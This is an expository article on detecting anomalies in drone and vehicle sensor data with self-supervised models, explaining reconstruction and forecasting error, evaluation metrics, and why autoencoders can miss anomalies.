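# Using prediction and reconstruction error from self-supervised models to detect anomalies in the sensor streams of drones and road vehicles

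## Sensor streams, normal operation and kinds of anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from what is normal. In the sensor streams of drones and road vehicles, such a departure can be the first sign of a broken part or an unfamiliar road. One popular way to find anomalies is to train a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, on recordings of ordinary trips. The network learns either to compress a stretch of data and rebuild it or to forecast the next sensor readings. On later trips, software on the vehicle compares the network's output with the real readings. A small difference suggests that the trip resembles the training recordings, and the software raises an alarm when the difference is large.

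The alarm is based on the plausible but sometimes false assumption that a network trained only on normal trips will predict or reconstruct anything else poorly.

### What the vehicles record

Driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor with deliberately overlapping coverage. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains a thousand 20-second scenes from cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that builds a three-dimensional picture from reflected laser light. The same cars logged their GPS position and the output of an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation (*Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). Commercial vehicles carry more sensors. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis in US cities, announced a sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones. Waymo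 (2026) describes how these sensors make up for each other's limits. Cameras detect the colour of a traffic light, but rain and grime can block their view. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance. Radar tracks the distance and speed of objects through rain and snow. The microphones often pick up an ambulance's siren and direction of travel before it comes into view.

A small drone records less data per second than a road vehicle, but more about its own state. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) lists the sensors that PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can log: GPS, three redundant inertial units, a magnetometer for heading, a barometer for altitude, a distance sensor, and optical flow, which gives speed from the apparent movement of the ground. PX4 also logs battery voltage and current, and the commands it sends to the motors. A detector can use these commands to check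 whether the drone responds as expected. For example, altitude should rise when thrust increases. The list does not include sound, so monitoring propeller noise requires adding a microphone.

The two kinds of data differ greatly in size. A frame from Waymo's newest camera has 17 million pixels, while a barometer reading is a single number.

### Why the training data are normal

Failures are rare in these streams. Waymo's safety figures through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle occurred 0.29 times per million miles, or about 79 times in total, and about three crashes involved a serious injury. Those counts include collisions that other drivers caused. Three crashes are too few to train a model on. Difficult situations that end well are scarce too. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 driving segments,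 about 12 hours in all, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If 0.03% is a share of driving time, 12 hours of such material corresponds to at least 40,000 hours on the road.

Researchers often create drone anomalies deliberately, by cutting propellers or corrupting sensor readings in software. Kabaoglu and Sariel object that faults made this way may not reflect real conditions, and that reproducing an anomaly in real flight can cause an accident. They write that waiting for an anomaly to happen naturally may take hundreds of flights.

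More data would not fully solve the problem. *AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for driving images, argues that nobody can list all possible road hazards at training time, so a detector should not assume what form a hazard will take. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, make the same point about anomaly detection in general: the few labelled anomalies usually fail to represent all the ways of being abnormal. The common answer is to model normal operation and treat departures from the model as suspect. Normal operation, which many papers call "nominal", means the conditions and behaviour that engineers want the training recordings to represent. Where good labels exist, however, methods that learn from them often do better, as Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies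 for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*.

A self-supervised model takes its training target from the data, with no human labels. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code, so its target is the input itself. A forecasting model's target is what the sensors record a moment later. Someone still has to choose which recordings count as normal, so Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, call the arrangement semi-supervised. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish five families of detector, including reconstruction, forecasting and methods that use a network's confidence in its outputs.

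### The residual, an older relative

Control engineers were comparing predictions with measurements long before neural networks became practical. They used equations for a machine to compute what a sensor should read, and called the difference between the measured and computed values a residual. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a 1997 glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines the residual as a fault indicator.

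If the autopilot of a 1.5-kilogram drone commands 18 newtons of upward thrust, Newton's second law gives an upward acceleration of 18/1.5 − 9.8 = 2.2 metres per second squared. If the inertial sensors, after correction for gravity, give 0.4, the residual is 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8. A chipped propeller, a downdraught or a parcel not counted in the 1.5 kilograms would explain the residual.

Much of the skill in using residuals lies in telling their possible causes apart. Kabaoglu and Sariel cite earlier work requiring that a good residual respond to particular faults and not others, stay non-zero for as long as the fault lasts, and return to zero otherwise. A self-supervised forecaster still subtracts a predicted value from the measured one, but the prediction comes from a network instead of equations. This extends the method to more systems and sensors, since small drones are hard to model exactly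 and no equation predicts the next camera image of a street. However, the error isn't designed to respond to one fault and not another, so it can rise for any reason.

### Fault, failure, anomaly, novel input

A fault is a defect in a component. Suppose a drone in steady cruise has a hairline crack in a landing leg, but all its sensor readings are normal and it flies as it should. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call such a fault dormant because it has not yet caused an error.

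A failure is the loss of a required function, such as staying on the road. Failures usually come with other symptoms, but not always. If a clerk mistypes an address, a delivery drone can fly a routine route and land gently at the wrong house. The delivery has failed, although no component is defective and the flight matches both its plan and the training recordings. (Avižienis and colleagues would call the typing mistake a fault, since they use the word for any cause of an error.) Definitions also differ on whether a failure must be permanent. In the IFAC glossary, a failure is a permanent interruption, while Avižienis and colleagues allow for correct service to resume. By their definition, a car that leaves its lane and recovers has failed for a few seconds.

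An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour or input, whether or not it is harmful. For example, a power line may cause a brief spike in a drone's magnetometer readings while every part works and the drone keeps flying. If the training recordings accidentally included similar spikes, this one will resemble data the network was trained on.

A novel input is one unlike the training recordings, whether or not anything is wrong. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The dark images are novel even if the operator planned the night flight and expects them. Researchers often call such data "out-of-distribution", though Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no agreed precise definition.

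In many accidents, fault, anomaly and failure are successive stages. For example, a chipped propeller (fault) causes vibration (anomaly), which ends in a crash (failure). But a model trained only on normal recordings is best suited to detecting novelty, and some researchers treat novelty and anomaly as the same thing. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), which describes a monitor for automated cars, counts as an anomaly any behaviour that is absent from the training data or poorly represented there. Ruff and colleagues distinguish the cases in principle: among cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed is an outlier, and a newly bred cat is a novelty. They still merge them in practice because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. This is convenient for whoever builds the detector, but a planned night flight, even if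 it is new to the model, calls for a very different response from a failing motor.

### Three forms of anomaly

A point anomaly is a single reading far from all the others, like the magnetometer spike. A fixed limit on the sensor's value often catches it without a learned model.

A contextual anomaly is a reading that is abnormal in its context but would be normal in another. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon. Kabaoglu and Sariel's drone example is a vertical acceleration that differs from gravity during stable flight. The same value would be normal during a climb. A fixed limit cannot catch such a reading because the value lies inside the normal range, so a model that takes the surrounding readings into account should be useful. *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose among detectors, reports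 that reconstruction and forecasting methods are particularly accurate on contextual anomalies. Boggia and colleagues suggest that forecasting may work better than reconstruction when the signal changes quickly.

A collective anomaly is a set of readings, usually a sequence, that is abnormal as a whole even though each reading may look normal on its own. If a barometer sticks at 40 metres during a climb, each reading is a plausible altitude, but the run of identical values is wrong. Slow drift is similar but harder to detect, because no single step looks like a change. The length of the sequence a model receives at once therefore limits which anomalies it can detect.

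Kabaoglu and Sariel also call it a collective anomaly when a drone gains height while its thrust falls. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) would separate that case from the stuck barometer, because the inconsistency is between channels at one moment rather than over time. A model that handles each sensor separately cannot detect that thrust and altitude are inconsistent.

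### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector gives each stretch of data, or window, an anomaly score, and software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a test set has 1,000 normal windows and 10 abnormal ones, and the scores fall into three bands.

| Anomaly score | Normal windows | Abnormal windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 800 | 1 |
| Medium | 150 | 1 |
| High | 50 | 8 |
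| Total | 1,000 | 10 |

With the threshold between medium and high, 8 of the 10 abnormal windows raise an alarm, a detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) of 80%. So do 50 of the 1,000 normal windows, a false alarm rate of 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8 of 58, or about 14%. Lowering the threshold to include the medium band raises the detection rate to 90%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 20% and reduces precision to 9 of 209, or about 4%.

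AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal window scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. The table's 10 abnormal and 1,000 normal windows form 10,000 pairs. Each of the eight high-scoring abnormal windows scores above 950 normal windows and ties with 50, which gives 975 points. The medium-scoring one adds 800 + 75 = 875 points and the low-scoring one adds 400. The total is 9,075, so the AUROC is about 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

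The detector's AUROC is 0.91, but if each window lasts one second, its 5% false alarm rate means 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving. Real anomalies are also far rarer than one window in a hundred. If the test had 10,000 normal windows instead of 1,000, with the same distribution of scores, the detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC would not change, but only 8 of 508 alarms would be correct, a precision under 2%. Test sets tend to have a much higher share of anomalies than real driving, so benchmark precision is a poor guide to precision in service unless the reader knows the proportion of anomalies in the test set.

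### The inference in five premises

The step from "the error went up" to "the vehicle is in danger" rests on five claims.

1. The training recordings hold only normal operation and cover its variety.
2. The model therefore errs little on new normal data.
3. It errs more on abnormal data.
4. One threshold separates the two and stays valid in service.
5. What the alarm flags matters for safety, and the alarm comes in time to act.

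The two halves of premise 1 are hard to satisfy together, because covering the variety of normal operation takes many hours of recording, and more hours bring more anomalies. Kabaoglu and Sariel's UAV-SEAD dataset holds 1,396 real flights, from aircraft at various stages of development, and expert reviewers found only 900 of them free of detectable anomalies. Training on the whole dataset as "normal" would therefore teach a model a fair amount of abnormal flying.

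Premise 2 relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. They write normal operation as a probability distribution with density p⁺ and define anomalies as the points x where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for a small threshold τ. They assume that the remaining region, where normal data are dense, is small enough to learn. Nobody can compute p⁺ for a city street, so the model's error is used as a proxy. Even with a well-chosen training set, this proxy can be wrong on normal data because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a model may do poorly on legitimate inputs that were rare in training.

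Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because training lowers the error on normal recordings but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. Bouman and Heskes prove for simple linear autoencoders, and show by experiment for more complex ones, that a network can perfectly reconstruct some inputs that lie far from all its training data. Camera images add a subtler difficulty. Ruff and colleagues observe that an anomaly in meaning can lie close to normal data in raw pixels, just as a dog may resemble some cats more than those cats resemble cats of other breeds. For example, a grey mattress on grey asphalt changes few pixels by much.

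Premise 4 requires more than a difference on average. A perfect detector, in Bouman and Heskes's sense, scores every anomaly higher than every normal reading. No threshold separates the two completely in the table above. A good threshold can also become unreliable, because normal data change with the lighting or with a new make of sensor.

Premise 5 is about the world rather than the model. The planned night flight may raise an unnecessary alarm, while the cracked landing leg raises none until touchdown. Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether monitoring can show, before a system fails, that it will perform poorly. Delay alone can prevent this. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second, so a detector that averages its error over two seconds to suppress noise may not raise the alarm until the car has travelled another 28 metres.

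## Reconstruction error

Premise 3 is that a model errs more on abnormal data than on normal data. This is easiest to examine in an autoencoder, because a reader can follow the arithmetic by hand.

### How an autoencoder scores an input

An autoencoder joins two networks, an encoder that produces the code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it. Bahavan, Suman and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection using Deep Reconstruction and Forecasting for Autonomous Systems*, built one for a drone's inertial sensors. Its input is three consecutive readings of six channels (acceleration along three axes and rotation about them), which makes 18 numbers. The encoder turns these into a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder produces 18 numbers again. Software then compares the copy with the original by mean squared error:

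error = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here xⱼ is one of the n input numbers and x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt value. For a camera, the n numbers are the pixel values. Training adjusts both networks until the average error on normal recordings is small. On later trips the networks stay fixed, and the error serves as the anomaly score.

Because the formula averages over the whole input, a small object can have little effect on the result. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an obstacle covers 1% of a camera image. If the network's reconstruction is off by 0.3 at each obstacle pixel and exact everywhere else, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009. A faint haze that leaves every pixel off by 0.04 gives 0.04² = 0.0016, nearly twice as much.

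The usual argument for detecting anomalies by reconstruction error assumes that the network compresses its input into a short code. The values in a normal recording are related to one another, as thrust is to climb or a pixel to its neighbours, so a few numbers can represent many. Because the code is too short to hold everything, the network has to keep the relations that recur in normal data. An input that breaks those relations loses information in the encoder, so its reconstruction differs from the original.

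The width of the code can greatly affect how well reconstruction error detects anomalies. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on single handwritten digits from MNIST and treated all other digits as anomalies. With 2 as the normal digit, the error reached an AUROC of 0.90 with a code of 4 numbers, but only 0.65 with a code as large as the image. A code that wide lets the network come close to copying any input. With 1 as the normal digit, the width made almost no difference. The drone autoencoder's code is wider than its input, so something other than compression has to limit what it can copy.

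### Two wheel-speed sensors

Suppose a car has two wheel-speed sensors that agree in all the training data, at every speed from 0 to 30 metres per second. A code of one number is enough to reconstruct both readings. The encoder averages them, the decoder outputs the average twice, and the training error is zero. In effect, the model has learned the line on which the two readings are equal.

If one sensor starts to fail and the pair reads (20, 24), the code is 22 and the copy is (22, 22). The differences are −2 and 2, so the mean squared error is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Both readings are ordinary speeds, so a separate limit on each sensor would pass them, but the autoencoder flags them because they differ.

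Suppose a unit-conversion bug multiplies both readings by ten, giving (300, 300). The code is 300 and the copy is (300, 300), so the error is 0 and the autoencoder does not flag the pair, even though it implies a speed of 1,080 kilometres per hour. A one-line range check that rejects any speed above 100 metres per second would catch it.

Some faults are missed by both reconstruction error and the range check. If the two sensors share a power supply and it fails on a motorway, they read (0, 0), as they do when the vehicle is stopped at a red light. The reconstruction error is 0 and the readings are within range, so only a third signal, such as GPS speed, would reveal the fault.

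### What the variants change

Unlike the plain autoencoder described so far, a variational autoencoder encodes each input as a narrow distribution of possible codes. Training adds a penalty that pulls these distributions towards a bell curve centred on zero, so the decoder learns to produce normal-looking data from codes near the centre. It can still reconstruct abnormal inputs too. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), which concerns a particle detector at CERN, cites evidence that variational autoencoders are prone to this problem.

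A masked autoencoder is trained to fill in hidden parts of its input from the parts that remain. With the wheel sensors, if the second reading of (20, 24) were hidden, the network would predict 20, an error of 4. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this method to spectrograms, which are images of sound by time and frequency. The training error counts only the hidden patches, and hiding 30% of the image in small patches worked best. In use, the network receives the whole spectrogram and reconstructs all of it.

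Choosing what to mask is harder in sensor streams. *LEARN-TS* (2026) masks the same stretch of time in every channel so that the network cannot simply copy values from another channel. As a result, one wheel sensor can no longer help to predict the other at the same moment. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) describes two problems with masking. Random masks can hide so much that the network reconstructs normal stretches badly, while regularly spaced masks can leave enough of an anomaly visible for the network to reconstruct the rest.

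The memory-augmented autoencoder in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) stores a list of typical codes learned from normal data. It replaces each new code with a weighted mix of the stored ones before decoding, and gives the most weight to those most similar to the new code. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the network sets very small weights to zero so that it cannot reconstruct an anomaly by combining small amounts of many codes. Suppose the wheel-speed memory holds the codes 0, 10, 20 and 30. No mix of these can exceed 30, so (300, 300) is reconstructed as (30, 30) at best, with an error of at least 270² = 72,900.

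### Zero error far from all training data

The (300, 300) case generalizes beyond two sensors. The proof by Bouman and Heskes covers every linear autoencoder and builds on an analysis that Bourlard and Kamp published in 1988. It begins with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the d directions in which the data vary most. Each reading is a row x of n numbers with the average subtracted, and the d directions are the columns of a matrix V. The directions are perpendicular and of length one, so VᵀV = I, the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The code is c = xV, and the copy is x̂ = cVᵀ = xVVᵀ.

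Now choose any code c at all and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Its copy is

â = aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so the error is exactly zero. The length of a equals the length of c, and nothing limits c. Moving outward from the edge of the training codes therefore gives inputs as far from all the training data as one likes, each with zero error.

A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has the encoder VC and the decoder C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix. Their product is again VVᵀ, because CC⁻¹ cancels. Adding constant offsets to the encoder and decoder changes nothing, because the best offsets only subtract the average and add it back. For the wheel sensors, V is the single column (1/√2, 1/√2), and the points with zero error form the line where the readings agree.

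Practical autoencoders are non-linear, and many use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes show that for data on a diagonal line, like the wheel speeds, the simplest ReLU autoencoder learns the same weights as the linear one, plus an offset that keeps the ReLU's input positive for every training reading. The input is also positive for readings further up the line, so the autoencoder still reconstructs (300, 300) exactly.

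For less tidy data, they relied on experiments. They drew 100 points from one cluster, 100 from each of two clusters, or 100 from a noisy parabola, and trained small networks to compress each pair of coordinates into a single number and then reconstruct the pair. The ReLU networks reconstructed points well outside the data almost perfectly, in some places better than much of the normal data. This happens because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear one from there outward. With two clusters, the error was also low in a patch between them.

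Networks with sigmoid activations, which flatten out at large inputs, did better because they did not reconstruct distant points. With two clusters, though, there was still a band where the error was lower than for many normal points. Sigmoid networks are also harder to train when they have many layers.

The drone autoencoder fits this pattern. Bahavan and colleagues built it from LSTM layers, which are designed for sequences and whose outputs normally level off in a similar way. It found 99% of the abnormal readings at a precision of 97%. But the team had labelled a reading abnormal if any channel went beyond the highest or lowest value in the normal data. The test shows that an autoencoder can detect readings outside the normal range, but it cannot show any advantage over a range check because the labels came from one.

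### A search for images that fool the network

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder, the usual type for images, on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. Its code had only two numbers, far too few for it to simply copy its input. With two numbers per code, they could plot all the codes on a plane, decode points across the plane into artificial images, and feed each image back through the autoencoder.

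An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructed an image that shares strokes with those digits but looks like none of them with an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while its lowest training error was 1.61. Any error threshold low enough to flag either image would also flag every image that autoencoder was trained on.

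These worst cases came from a deliberate search, and how easy they were to find depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some bad regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. At least one region of low error outside the bulk of the data was not a fault, since it held slanted 1s that a person would accept as normal. Bouman and Heskes worry that an engineer who has only normal data cannot tell whether a particular network will fail.

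### Anomalies that nobody designed

Tests with ordinary anomalies give a better idea of how often reconstruction error is misleading. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, rebuilt the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. The AUROC was 0.866, so the error is quite informative even in a network known to miss some anomalies.

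Reconstruction error did much worse in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), which trained a network on nine digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly. When the tenth was 1, the AUROC was 0.131, far below chance, so the 1s usually had a lower error than the normal digits. A network that can reconstruct a 4 and a 7 can also reconstruct the strokes in a 1. Denouden and colleagues did the reverse, with 1 as the only normal digit, and got an AUROC of 0.999. Reconstruction error partly measures how complicated an input is, so a simple anomaly can have a lower error than complicated normal data.

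The bias towards simple inputs could matter for a car's camera, because a lens covered in mud might produce something close to a plain grey image. Yoon and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and tested it on plain grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, so almost every grey image scored as more normal than almost every photograph. In experiments by Yamaç and colleagues, a variational autoencoder trained on sharp photographs rebuilt strongly blurred ones with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on sharp ones. Their plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.44 on images with rain.

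Narrowing the code does not always help. The CMS Collaboration trained autoencoders on eight measured properties of simulated particle jets and tested them on jets from hypothetical dark-matter particles. The AUROC ended close to 0.5 whether the code had six numbers or two. It rose early in training, then fell while the error on normal data was still decreasing, which developers would usually take as a sign of progress.

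### Repairs and the case against them

One fix is to also measure the code's distance from the codes of the training data. Denouden and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, the number of standard deviations between a point and the average, adjusted for correlations. They scale this distance and the reconstruction error by their usual spread and add them. If the wheel-speed training data are spread evenly from 0 to 30, the average code is 15 and the standard deviation is about 8.7. The code for the reading (300, 300) is then about 33 standard deviations from the average. The code for (20, 24) is less than one standard deviation away, but the reconstruction error reveals that anomaly.

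On MNIST, the combined score improved the AUROC for eight of the ten digits but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. Bouman and Heskes argue that distance in the code does not always work in practice, because an anomaly's code can land among the normal codes or on the border between two normal groups. There is little evidence from cars. Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) tested both reconstruction error and code values on simulated highway images in *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*. Results were promising in some cases but varied between experiments, and the researchers wanted both methods tested on real data before use in cars.

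Memory modules limit the decoder directly, as the wheel-speed example showed. Bouman and Heskes object that they make the network much worse at rebuilding normal data and harder to train. The results of Gong and colleagues suggest that the benefit can outweigh the poorer reconstruction, since the AUROC rose on every image and video dataset they tried. The gains were small, though, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.571 to 0.609, which is still poor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection*, designed a memory whose stored items enclose most normal codes and leave abnormal ones outside.

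A third approach trains the network to reconstruct normal recordings from deliberately corrupted versions, called pseudo-anomalies. *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies* (Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) creates them by pasting foreign patches into video and skipping frames, which requires guessing in advance what anomalies look like. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network to add as much noise as possible while keeping the result easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct. The noise therefore keeps targeting abnormal inputs that the autoencoder still reconstructs well. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.601 to 0.678, compared with 0.632 for plain random noise.

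Bouman and Heskes call these results promising but note that nobody has measured how much of the gain came from removing low-error regions far from the data. This matters for the wheel sensors because corrupting (20, 20) into (20, 24) teaches the network to restore agreement between the sensors, which it already does. Training won't correct the low error at pairs like (300, 300) unless the corrupted examples include such pairs.

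Energy-based normalisation deals with distant points directly. Yoon and colleagues turn the error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−error/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities sum to one. A low error on other inputs therefore leaves less probability for the normal data. During training, a random search moves towards inputs that the network currently reconstructs well. Training then raises the error on the inputs it finds and lowers it on the real data, and these changes cancel when the two sets match.

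For the wheel sensors, zero error along an infinite line would make Ω infinite, so the model must leave some error along that line. If it shrank every deviation from the average speed of 15 by a tenth, it would reconstruct (300, 300) as (271.5, 271.5), an error of about 812. This would also add a small error on normal data, with (30, 30) reconstructed as (28.5, 28.5), an error of 2.25.

This method raised the AUROC for the held-out digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919, and for the grey images from 0.006 to 0.963. Bouman and Heskes cite it as an example of the constraint that ordinary training lacks. However, training can be unstable. When the CMS Collaboration tried the method, the network at first pushed the errors up without limit. A modified version ran stably for a while, but then its AUROC began to fall even though the two errors it balances still matched.

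To fix this, they minimised the Wasserstein distance, the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, between the training data and the inputs found by the search. Training became stable, and detection was best at the best point in training. Training can take up to ten times as long as for a plain autoencoder, but the finished detector runs just as fast. Each input in the test had only eight numbers, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on camera images.

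### Replies from 2026

Yamaç and colleagues respond directly to Bouman and Heskes, arguing that reconstruction can fail in two opposite ways. To illustrate both with the wheel sensors, suppose the training data also include tight left turns, in which the right wheel runs 1.2 times as fast as the left, giving pairs such as (5, 6). Normal data now lie on two lines. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code cannot follow both, so it rebuilds some normal driving badly and raises false alarms. With a two-number code it follows both, but it also copies every other pair, including anomalies such as (5, 20). Yamaç and colleagues prove more generally that a linear model which rebuilds several families of normal data must also rebuild every sum of points from those families.

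A non-linear network could fit only the two lines, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. The method therefore corrupts normal inputs and adds a penalty whenever the output stays too close to the corrupted version. A second autoencoder, trained the same way on the first one's codes, is meant to detect anomalies that the first one misses. On the 4, 5 and 7 test, widening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, and the full method reached 0.929.

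The gain was larger on damaged photographs. Across 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater images, the plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.504 and the repaired one 0.941. The repaired autoencoder reached 0.958 on rain, although its training had included none. This is encouraging for vehicle cameras, but the mathematical guarantee covers only inputs close to the kinds of damage used in training.

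In *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026) argue that mean squared error lets extreme values dominate training. They compress large values before computing the error and report an AUROC of 99.0% on MVTec-AD, a benchmark of industrial inspection images, which vary far less than street scenes.

Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the trained network for abnormal inputs that it reconstructs well, whichever repair an engineer chooses. A grid of points is enough when the code has two numbers. For longer codes, they suggest an optimiser that starts from a code and adjusts it step by step. This search can find blind spots but cannot prove that none remain.

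## Next-frame prediction error

An autoencoder can miss an anomaly because its input already contains the reading it has to reconstruct. A forecasting network receives only earlier readings, and its prediction error is the difference between its forecast and the reading that then arrives.

A forecaster can detect the start of the unit-conversion bug in the wheel-speed sensors but may miss it afterwards. Suppose the bug appears while the car is driving at 30 metres per second. The autoencoder rebuilt the faulty readings, (300, 300), with zero error. A forecaster that received (30, 30) a tenth of a second earlier outputs roughly (30, 30), so its mean squared error is about 270² = 72,900. A tenth of a second later, the newest reading in its input is (300, 300). If it has learned that wheel speeds barely change between readings, it outputs (300, 300), and the error drops back to zero for as long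 as the speed is steady.

The autoencoder's main difficulty was with premise 3 (a larger error on abnormal data), but a forecaster can fail premise 2 as well, by making large errors on new normal data. An autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly, whereas nobody can forecast perfectly whether the driver ahead will brake.

### From past frames to a score

*Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes its detector as the first to compare a forecast video frame with the real one. The network receives four consecutive frames and predicts the fifth. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and real frames in pixel values and in the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which keeps edges sharp. It also reduces the difference in optical flow, because a frame can be nearly right in every pixel and still imply the wrong motion.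 A second network learns to tell forecasts from real frames, which trains the first to produce more realistic images.

The score for each frame is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

M is the highest possible pixel value. If M is 1, an error of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 20, so a low value suggests an anomaly. Liu and colleagues then rescale the values within each video so that its best frame scores 1 and its worst scores 0. This rescaling is hard to use on board a vehicle because the worst frame isn't known until the trip is over, and even an uneventful trip would have a frame that scores 0. A vehicle would need fixed limits from earlier recordings.

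On four sets of footage from fixed cameras, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.728 to 0.954. Pedestrians were the normal content, and the anomalies were events such as passing bicycles, running and thrown objects. A video autoencoder scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower on all four sets, so forecasting seems to beat reconstruction when the camera stands still.

### How far ahead to forecast

A forecaster can copy the last frame it received, which is often nearly right a fraction of a second later. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) measured this in *Does the Action Matter?*, using video from moving cars. Their network forecasts a map that labels each pixel as road, car, pole and so on. The score is the average overlap between the forecast and true regions, where 100 is perfect. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, repeating the last map scored 55.8 at 0.18 seconds ahead and 40.8 at 0.54 seconds,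 while the trained network scored 70.2 and 57.0.

When a network forecasts further ahead, it can rely less on copying its input and has to model how things move. In one example in *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023), the next-frame error was no more pronounced for abnormal objects than for normal ones, but detection improved for frames further ahead. The method forecasts from a single frame so that the network cannot extend an abnormal movement from earlier frames.

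Forecasting further ahead delays detection, because software cannot check a half-second forecast until that half-second has passed. It also makes normal events harder to forecast.

### When the camera moves

When a car is moving, almost every pixel in its camera image changes from frame to frame. Suppose a car turns at 20 degrees per second, and its camera has a 90-degree field of view and takes images 512 pixels wide. In a fifth of a second the car turns 4 degrees, which shifts objects in the middle of the image by about 18 pixels. A network that forecast straight driving would misplace every lamp post and window frame. As with the faint haze in the reconstruction example, error spread over the whole image can easily outweigh the error from a small obstacle.

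In *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested the frame predictor of Liu and colleagues on dashcam video. They collected 1,500 accident clips from YouTube and fine-tuned the predictor on driving footage. Its AUROC on the accident clips was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. A video autoencoder reached 0.495.

Their own method forecasts the boxes around cars and pedestrians instead of pixels, with a forecast of the camera car's own motion as an extra input. When they compared each forecast box with the observed one, the AUROC was still only 0.497. Their best AUROC, 0.601, came from measuring how much forecasts of the same moment, made at different earlier times, disagreed with each other, without using the observed boxes. This helped because object trackers tend to lose vehicles that twist and deform in a crash, so the observed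 boxes are least reliable during the accidents the method is meant to detect. Even 0.601 is weak, perhaps partly because the training videos came from intersections around San Francisco and the accident clips from various dashcams in East Asia.

*FTDMamba* (2026) reports that earlier detectors fail to distinguish background changes caused by a drone's own movement from true anomalies. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) warns that background motion can cause false alarms when the camera is on a vehicle.

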